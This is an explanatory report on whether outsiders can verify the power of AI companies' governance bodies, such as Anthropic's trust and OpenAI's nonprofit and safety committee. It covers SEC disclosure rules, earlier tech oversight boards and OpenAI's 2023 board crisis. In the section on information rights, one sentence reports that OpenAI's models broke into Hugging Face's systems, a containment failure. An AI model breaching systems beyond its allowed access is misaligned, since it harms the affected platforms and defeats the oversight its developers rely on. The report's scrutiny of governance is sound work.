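# Disclosure demands for verifying the authority of AI companies' governance bodies

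## The governance bodies of AI companies and what there is to verify

Several companies that build advanced AI have placed a body above or beside their management and given it a duty to people other than shareholders. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, a trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints the directors of the business, and a committee of that nonprofit can stop the release of a model on safety grounds. A governance body, as in these examples, is a board, trust, nonprofit or committee that the company says holds power over its management.

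The companies present such bodies as a safeguard. Executives who must raise money and keep up with rivals have reasons to release a model early, and a body with other duties could hold them back. Outsiders have found it hard to tell whether such a body would do so, because much of its power comes from contracts and resolutions that companies keep private, and companies publish no minutes of the meetings where that power might be used. Campaigners and others have therefore asked for the documents that create these powers and for records of their use.

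### Boards, committees, nonprofits and trusts

Every corporation has a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and oversees management. Stockholders usually elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for breach of duty. When Anthropic announced its trust, it concluded that because only stockholders hold those rights, the main accountability mechanisms in corporate law all push directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

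Three large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have no trust or nonprofit above the company board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent, and comes under Alphabet's board. Meta has its own board, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes that elect it. xAI belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk held 85.1% of the voting power shortly before the company went public in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under the terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for that offering, Musk can elect a majority of the directors through one class of shares and the rest through his share of the combined vote. Zuckerberg and Musk both rely on dual-class stock. This arrangement leaves voting control with a few insiders, usually the founders, even after outside investors have bought in (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share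 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's business. PBCs are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. PBC status widens what directors may consider but doesn't change who can dismiss them. Anthropic acknowledged this when it explained why it also wanted a trust.

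A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board assigns a subject such as audit, pay or safety. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A board can usually change the powers of a committee it creates, or dissolve it, so the committee is about as independent as the board.

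A controlling nonprofit is a charity with the right to choose a company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety practices at both organizations. A charity has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to its mission, and a state attorney general represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

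Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose purpose is to elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out a plan for the number of directors it elects to rise in stages, and by the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust had the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. Class T stock carries no claim on profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI's business when the restructuring closed in October 2025, so it gains when the business does. The trust's power is limited because a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders.

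### The documents that create the power

Several kinds of document set out these powers. The charter is the only one that a private Delaware corporation has to file publicly. Anthropic was such a corporation until November 2026, and OpenAI Group still is.

| Document | What it settles | Public by default for a private Delaware company? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter (certificate of incorporation) | Share classes, voting rights, who elects which directors | Yes, the state supplies copies |
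| Bylaws | How directors and stockholders call meetings, vote and form committees | No |
| Trust agreement | The trust's purpose, the trustees' powers, who may amend or enforce them | No |
| Voting agreement | How the shareholders who sign it must vote, for instance for named directors | No |
| Board resolution, or a written consent that directors sign without meeting | A committee's members and powers | No |
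| Contract between affiliated entities | What one entity owes another, such as approval rights, staff or information | No |

Stockholders can ask a Delaware company for some of its books and records if they have a proper purpose. Members of the public cannot.

In early October 2026, the pseudonymous outsider loops (2026) described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* the seven seats on Anthropic's board and the trust's right to fill four of them. But the charter relied on a separate voting agreement even for the definition of "Founders", and neither that agreement nor the trust agreement was public. As a result, loops could not rule out that the voting agreement obliged the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Someone with only the charter could tell that the trust elected directors, but not whether it was free to choose them.

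The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) is public, but for the SSC's powers it refers to two other documents: a written consent of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024, and a contract in which the business grants the committee "an effective approval right". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners that follows OpenAI's restructuring, was still asking for the text of both in September 2026.

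When a company sells shares to the public, however, it must attach its important contracts to the registration statement it files with the US securities regulator, the SEC. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 filing. They include an arrangement that lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities. Anthropic's trust agreement came out the same month, and the company closed its share offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has not yet gone through this process.

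### Authority on paper and authority in use

A governance body's authority on paper consists of the powers that legal documents give it, while its authority in use consists of the powers it has exercised, especially against management's wishes. A company can accurately describe a body's authority on paper without telling outsiders anything about its authority in use.

Suppose two companies' boards adopt the same resolution, which says "the committee can delay a release". At one company, the committee receives test results for each new model three weeks before the planned launch. Two analysts who work only for the committee review them, and engineers cannot ship the model until the chair signs. At the other company, the committee consists of part-time directors who meet once a quarter, have no staff and learn of launches from the press. The statement is true at both companies, so publishing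 the resolution would not help anyone tell them apart, but a dated list of what each committee received would show the difference.

Any claim that a body has authority over management therefore raises four questions, and each has a matching demand for disclosure:

1. Does the power exist on paper? Outsiders need the governing documents.
2. Who can remove or override the body? They need the terms on amendment, removal and enforcement.
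3. Does the body have the information and staff to use its power? They need its information rights, meaning its rights to documents, staff, advisers and advance notice without management's consent.
4. Has the body used the power when management objected? They need delay records: dated accounts of safety reviews that postponed, restricted or stopped a model, and of who decided.

A governance body's powers depend on how the documents define their terms, so a company's summary is a poor substitute for the documents themselves. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues", and the SSC's approval right covers the same subject. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI has not publicly explained what that phrase covers. The coalition asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If such a contract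 falls outside the definition, the committee's veto over safety decisions does not apply to it.

A company can describe a governance body truthfully and still leave out how the body can be overridden. OpenAI's page on its structure mentions the Foundation's power to replace the directors of the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) adds that two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Anthropic said when it announced its trust that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Overlapping membership can weaken a body without any formal override. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment one year after the restructuring.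 If those directors put the business first, their power to dismiss its board is of little use, since they would be dismissing themselves. A body's instructions must also be enforceable, so if managers ignore one, somebody must have both the right and a reason to go to court.

OpenAI has committed to letting the SSC's chair attend all board and committee meetings of the business and to giving the chair whatever its directors regularly receive, along with anything further they get on safety and security. In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The coalition also could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier containment failures before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The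 right to attend meetings is of limited help if the directors have not been told about such failures either.

Evidence that governance bodies use their authority is the scarcest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no pushback. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does something, but it doesn't show what would happen if management refused, because on his account management never has. A record with no delays would also be ambiguous. Managers who expect a veto may fix a model before the committee sees it, so a strong committee might rarely need to object. An account of what management wanted, what the committee asked for and who gave way is therefore much more useful than a count of delays. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the SSC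 in September 2026, has invited this general kind of scrutiny. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

A single weakness can be enough to defeat a body's claim to authority. For example, a committee can do little if it has excellent governing documents but no information, or if it is well informed but management can dissolve it overnight. Outsiders learn the most from proof that a body once overruled unwilling managers, because it could hardly have done so without real powers and some knowledge of what was going on. But the members, the documents or the chief executive may have changed since then.

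### Who can act on an answer

Campaigners cannot compel anyone, but they can compare a company's promises with its conduct and report the differences to people who can. Not For Private Gain addressed its September 2026 assessment largely to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It went through OpenAI's commitments one by one and marked several "presumed compliant" because it found no public evidence either way.

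The attorneys general are in a much stronger position. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions of its restructuring, and senior executives of the business must be available to meet them at least once a quarter. They may already have answers that the public lacks. Publishing those answers would still let others judge whether the regulators are acting on what they know.

Investors want to know who controls the companies they invest in. In a June 2026 letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors objected that buyers of the shares on offer would have little or no say in the company's governance (CII, 2026). Where founders or a trust already hold the deciding votes, investors who learn this can pay less or not buy, but they cannot expect to vote the arrangement out. Investors can want the same documents as the campaigners without sharing their hopes. Whether a trust can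 really halt a product matters both to shareholders who would find that power reassuring and to those who would see it as a financial risk.

After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in 2026, they addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other bodies that they held responsible for safety oversight. An employee deciding whether to raise a concern, and with whom, needs to know which of these bodies can act on it. This information could also help people decide whether to join the company or stay there.

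Customers have said the least so far, though large ones have some leverage. A hospital or government department that builds a service on one company's model could make disclosure a condition of the contract and ask for notice whenever a safety body restricts that model.

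## What listed companies disclose about their boards, and two early technology oversight bodies

Campaigners want AI companies to publish information about their governance bodies, and listed companies already publish much of the same information about their boards and some of their committees. Before each annual shareholder vote, a listed US company sends its shareholders a proxy statement describing its directors and committees. It also reports certain events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days, and attaches its main governing documents to its filings as exhibits. The SEC's rules on these documents apply to Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and, since November 2026, Anthropic, but not to OpenAI while it stays private.

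The SEC wrote its disclosure rules with accounts, pay and board elections in mind. Some of them also apply to a safety committee, but the rules leave large gaps.

### The annual description of the board

The main rule on board disclosure is Item 407 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for everything in a filing except the financial statements. eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* requires a company to name the directors it considers independent under its stock exchange's definition and to describe the kinds of relationships the board weighed in deciding this. Shareholders would probably learn from this disclosure if a member of a safety committee had a consulting contract with the company. But the exchanges' definitions mostly concern jobs, payments and family ties, so a director can qualify as independent despite being an old friend of the founder whose votes put them on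 the board.

The company must say how often the board met and name any director who attended fewer than 75% of meetings. That percentage combines the board's meetings with those of every committee the director sat on, so a director can neglect one committee without the company having to name them. For example, a director who attends all ten board meetings and all six audit committee meetings but misses all four safety committee meetings has attended 16 of 20 meetings, or 80%.

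Item 407 also requires companies to name the members of their audit, nominating and pay committees, and to disclose how many times each committee met, briefly what it does, and where to find its charter, if it has one. It doesn't require this for a safety committee, although companies often volunteer the same facts. Alphabet's proxy statement shows how useful these facts can be. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and it met once by the end of the year, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The audit committee met thirteen times in 2025. It isn't unusual for a new committee to meet only once in its first three months, but it could hardly supervise closely if it met only once in a full year.

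Item 407 also covers the board's role in risk oversight, "such as how the board administers its oversight function". The SEC added this part in a 2009 release, available from govinfo, after investors asked for more information on corporate accountability. *SEC focuses on Item 407 board governance disclosure* (Shannon, 2023) describes how SEC staff later found that some companies' answers gave too little detail and wrote to them for more. A company can still comply with a paragraph saying only that the full board oversees major risks and that committees report to it.

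The best model for a safety committee is probably the audit committee's annual report. The committee has to state whether it:

- discussed the audited accounts with management;
- discussed with the auditors the matters that auditing standards require;
- received the auditors' letter about their own independence and discussed it with them;
- recommended, on that basis, that the board include the accounts in the annual report.

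The members' names appear below the statements. A safety committee could make similar statements about a model's test results, outside evaluators and release. Named people would then be vouching for specific steps, and a committee that had skipped one would have to admit it or lie. But the format does not record disagreements, so a committee that fought management for a month could publish the same report as one that agreed in ten minutes. The audit committee's report also carries less legal risk than most of the disclosures around it. Because the SEC does not treat it as "filed", it is normally exempt from Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets investors sue over false statements they relied on in filed documents.

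### Contracts that companies must attach

Item 601 of Regulation S-K lists the documents that a company must file in full, including the charter, the bylaws, instruments that define shareholders' rights, voting trust agreements and material contracts, as the table in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.600 — Exhibits* shows. In *What Are Form 10-K Exhibits?*, Hamilton calls material contracts the most important exhibits to an annual report and explains that companies must file those made outside the ordinary course of business. This rule does more than Item 407 to establish a governance body's authority on paper, because outsiders can read the terms on election, removal and amendment. Anthropic's exhibits became public under this rule.

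Item 601 does not cover committee charters, ordinary board resolutions or minutes. If OpenAI's business went public, it would probably have to file the contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's approval right, provided the contract was material. Item 601 does not clearly require it to file the nonprofit board's written consent. Companies also make the first judgment about what is material. Since 2019 they have been able to black out terms that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential without asking the SEC first, though SEC staff can demand the full text.

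### Events that companies must report within days

Outsiders could learn the most about a safety committee's authority in practice from disclosures under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. The item applies when a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. The company must describe the circumstances, list the committees the director sat on and file any letter the director wrote about leaving. It must also show the director its account and file any reply. If a member of a safety committee quit over the release of a model, the public would get an account that management did not control.

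The SEC has interpreted "disagreement" broadly. In 2006 Tom Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board over how its chair had handled an investigation into leaks. The company reported his resignation but not the reason, and in 2007 the SEC found that it had broken the rule. In the SEC staff's interpretation, reproduced by PwC, an objection to the process that the chair and other directors chose counts as a disagreement about the company's practices. The rule would probably also cover a director who resigned because management had bypassed the safety committee, even if the director had no objection to the model itself.

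Item 5.02 has several gaps. A director may cite family reasons and keep the real ones private. A company may decide not to renominate a troublesome director, which does not count as removal under another staff interpretation that PwC reproduces. The company must report only if the director, when told, resigns or refuses to stand. The item does not apply to a director who leaves the safety committee but stays on the board. It also covers only the listed company's own directors, so it would not require Anthropic to disclose that one of its trustees had resigned in protest.

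Under Item 5.03, a company must report changes to its charter or bylaws unless a proxy statement has already disclosed them. An amendment that removed a special share class's right to elect directors would therefore become public within days. But a board could usually weaken its safety committee by passing a resolution to rewrite the committee's charter, without amending the company's charter or bylaws or reporting the change.

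Item 5.07 requires companies to report the number of shareholder votes for and against each director and proposal, and the number of abstentions. These results can show that investors are unhappy with a member of the safety committee. Companies do not have to report results separately for each class of shares, so at a company with a dominant founder, outsiders cannot see exactly how the other shareholders voted.

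### What happens if the description is false

A company that misdescribes its safety committee on its website can be sued for securities fraud, but investors generally have to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly. Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements, is much stricter. People who bought the shares can sue over a material falsehood or the omission of a required fact without proving intent. The company has almost no defense, and its directors and underwriters can generally escape liability only by showing they took reasonable care.

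If a registration statement said that a committee could block any release, but a side agreement let the chief executive overrule it, Section 11 would give the company's lawyers a strong reason to catch the contradiction before filing. However, Section 11 damages depend on a fall in the share price, and defendants can reduce them by proving that something else caused the fall. The company may therefore owe no damages for a false claim about safety oversight if investors don't care about it.

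Rule 14a-9 prohibits materially false statements in proxy statements, as well as omissions that make other statements misleading. Both the SEC and shareholders can enforce it, but shareholders are in a weaker position where a founder controls the vote. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected a claim for damages by minority shareholders whose votes had not been needed to approve a merger, because they could not show that the misleading proxy statement had caused their loss.

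Vague language also protects companies from lawsuits. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected another suit against Hewlett-Packard, in which shareholders argued that the company's code of ethics had misled them about its chief executive's conduct. The court regarded the code as a statement of aspirations. By the same reasoning, a company takes very little risk in writing that its board is deeply committed to safety. A specific claim, such as that the committee met nine times and delayed one release, is riskier because a plaintiff could prove it false. Campaigners therefore get more from asking for dates, numbers and names than from asking for a fuller description of the company's approach.

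### Founders' votes and shareholder proposals

Stock exchanges relax their requirements for controlled companies, where a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Elon Musk's large majority of the votes puts SpaceX far above this threshold. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee. Under Item 407, a company that uses these exemptions must say so and explain why it qualifies. Shareholders can learn from this that a board lacks independence, but the disclosure gives them no way to change it.

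Rule 14a-8 lets eligible shareholders ask for changes by putting a proposal on the company's ballot, though the votes are usually advisory. In 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet to give its audit committee formal responsibility for AI. The proposal, recorded in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, covered both the development of AI and its risks to human rights. Other proposals asked for reports on how Alphabet and Meta oversee the data they use for AI. The table gives results from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) and corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*.

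| Company | Proposal in 2026 | Support | Estimated support without insiders' extra-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | No estimate |
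| Meta | Publish vote results by share class | 20.1% | Nearly half |
| Meta | One vote for every share | 26.5% | More than half |

Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.9% at Alphabet, so none of these proposals could pass without the founders' support. Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders, had about 8.4 billion votes, and shareholders cast about 12.4 billion in all. If every Class B share opposed a proposal, it could get at most about 32% of the vote. The proposal for equal votes came close to that maximum. The Alphabet estimates in the last column are based on the assumption that every Class B holder voted with the board.

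Founder control only partly explains the low support, though. Even without the Class B votes, just 11.5% of the votes at Alphabet favored the change to the audit committee's charter. At Amazon, which has one class of shares, a proposal for an AI advisory council to represent workers got almost no votes. Glass Lewis concluded that investors were reluctant to overrule a board unless the proposer had identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. The Alphabet results suggest that investors are more willing to ask for a report than to tell a board how to organize itself, so demands for disclosure may win more support than demands for new committees.

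A proposal can also prompt a company to disclose information even if it fails. Alphabet's board pointed to its new Risk and Compliance Committee when it opposed the proposal on its audit committee. There is no evidence that the proposal caused Alphabet to create the new committee, but shareholders now know which committee the board says is responsible, and they can track how often it meets.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

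The SEC may soon remove this route. In November 2025 its staff stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. Amazon had tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed to the exclusion of five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. Glass Lewis found that in 2026, without the staff's review, Amazon tried to exclude seven and none went to a vote.

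On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeded the agency's authority and intruded on state law. State law and companies' own documents would then determine which proposals shareholders see. No state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Shareholders who can afford it could still send out their own materials. But companies would have more freedom to cast other shareholders' proxies against a proposal left off the ballot, unless those shareholders ticked a box to prevent it, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). In December, investors including McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, were still lobbying Congress against the rescission.

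The rules on describing boards have changed much less. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, complained that companies' disclosures under the regulation did not always reflect what a reasonable investor would consider important. The SEC's first large proposal on board and executive disclosure after that statement, in November 2026, concerned pay. SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists Item 601 and Form 8-K among the rules to amend, but not Item 407. SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) does list Item 407, though at least part of that change is likely to be housekeeping, since one of the item's instructions refers to Rule 14a-8. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advised companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under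 the existing rules.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Two technology companies promised outside oversight of their decisions well before the current AI companies did, and they differed greatly in what they published. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove. This is not a board of directors. Facebook published the Oversight Board's charter and bylaws, and the agreement for a Delaware trust to which it committed an initial $130 million. The trust pays for the Oversight Board through a separate company. The trustees formally appoint the Oversight Board's members and can remove them for misconduct, but not for a decision about content.

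These documents let outsiders work out who pays the members and who can dismiss them. Outsiders can also compare Meta's conduct with its promises. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company unless compliance would break the law. The Board publishes each ruling with its reasons, so anyone can check whether Meta then restored or removed the post. Its broader policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly, and the Board's transparency reports record what the company did.

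The Board exercised its authority in its best-known case in May 2021, when it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company could not leave the suspension indefinite. Facebook then set a term of two years. The Board also disclosed that Facebook had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions. Counting unanswered questions is a simple way to measure whether an oversight body gets the information it wants, and an AI safety committee could publish the same figure without revealing anything about a model.

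A few months later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on cross-check, a system that gave many prominent users' posts special treatment. In its next transparency report, the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the system. The company had kept its overseers poorly informed even though the governing documents were public and the members were well known. Outsiders learned this because the Board could publish its own reports, which might have omitted the complaint if Facebook had written them.

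The published documents also show that the Board's powers are narrow, with no veto over products or general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board criticized the company that April for making the changes hastily, but could not stop them.

### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, news reports said that DeepMind's founders had got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's membership, its powers or any record of its work, and three years later journalists were still asking who sat on it.

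What is known comes mostly from people who spoke to reporters and biographers. According to Walter Isaacson's *Elon Musk* (2023), the board met only once, at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk as host. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor to DeepMind. Hal Hodson gave a different impression in the magazine *1843* in 2019, reporting that DeepMind and Google had signed an agreement before the sale that would put any human-level AI DeepMind built under the ethics board's control. Both accounts could be true if the board formally had large powers but never used them, but outsiders cannot tell without the agreement or a list of meetings.

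DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. The talks failed in 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Parmy Olson, which added that a body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's AI. By then management was largely supervising itself, and Google had never publicly announced that the original arrangement had ended.

Google was a listed company throughout, but the disclosure rules were little help. Serving on the ethics board did not make someone a director of Google, so Item 5.02 did not require a report when a member left. The purchase contract was probably not material under Item 601, because the price, reportedly about £400 million, was small for Google.

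DeepMind was more open about a panel it appointed in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals. It named the reviewers, who published annual reports that included criticisms of the company. Google disbanded the panel after announcing in November 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team. The panel's members and findings were public, and the closure drew immediate criticism.

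## OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 and the demand for board information rights

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do this. The nonprofit controlled the business and had no shareholders who could outvote its directors, and its independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. But Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so outsiders know more about this use of a governance body's authority than about any other at an AI company.

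### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Three of the board's six members were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independents voted Altman out and took Brockman off the board.

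Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He eventually took them to the independent directors and wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), a report from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he sent the 52-page memo only to those directors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also gave the board documentation.

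The public learned much less. In OpenAI's (2023) announcement, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. It named Murati as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest, and Murati soon moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

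More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Sutskever also signed, and later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had wanted Altman and Brockman to join Microsoft rather than found a competitor, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Field and Lopatto, 2026). On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following July.

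People still disagree about why the employees signed. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that there was "zero support" for the idea that staff had acted only for money. In Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), a former employee who had signed called this a lie. The former employee said that staff were about to sell shares to investors and "people had millions of dollars on the line", and that many did not trust Altman but thought the company would die without him.

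More information might have won the board some allies, though it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the share sale. Murati had given the directors evidence against Altman and still wanted him back, partly because, as she testified, the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. If the directors had spent a month investigating with their own lawyers, they would have had findings to show Murati, the staff and Microsoft, instead of a memo they were unwilling to publish.

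### What directors said they had not been told

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to the transcript in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said he had also given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

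Three former directors gave similar evidence for the trial in 2026. Toner testified that the news about ChatGPT hadn't surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, said that the whole board had expressed extreme concern at hearing nothing beforehand, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she has children with Musk, but her account of the launch matches Toner's. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. The board oversaw the business mainly by relying on the chief executive's reports, and McCauley said that directors had "real doubts" they could trust them, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

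Taylor, by then the board's chair, gave OpenAI's first reply to Toner. He said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and pointed to an outside law firm's review and to the employees who had asked for Altman's return. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund was a temporary legal arrangement and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Altman testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

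No court has decided who was right. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge agreed, so neither ruled on his main accusations. Altman's answer was about his intentions, but the directors' complaint was also about what information reached them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee its success, so an honest executive could have thought it too minor to mention. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell its board about every public launch would have covered ChatGPT whether or not the omission was innocent.

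### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, an internal review panel separate from the nonprofit's board of directors. The panel had to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of capability. The directors relied on it, so they needed to know whether the companies were sending models to it.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the panel's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that it had done so without the panel's prior review. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist* (2025) that the independent directors learned of the test when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway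 after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. Hagey also wrote that Altman once told the board that the panel had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test in India as one of the warning signs that preceded Altman's dismissal. At the trial, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers did not think a later model needed to go before the panel, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and sent the model through the review anyway, according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*.

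Musk's lawyer put a harsher version to an expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. He asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If this was the model Murati described, her testimony contradicts the assumption that there was no review. The review took place because one executive doubted what she had heard and made a call. A published list of approved models would have shown an ordinary approval, with no sign that anyone had tried to avoid the review.

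### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee an investigation, and on December 8, 2023, it hired the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined the complaints that had reached the old board and other issues they found during the investigation. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced the results and published a summary of a few paragraphs.

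WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his removal. It concluded that:

- the board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons;
- the directors had not acted out of worry about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and partners;
- the board had acted fast, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond;
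- the board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

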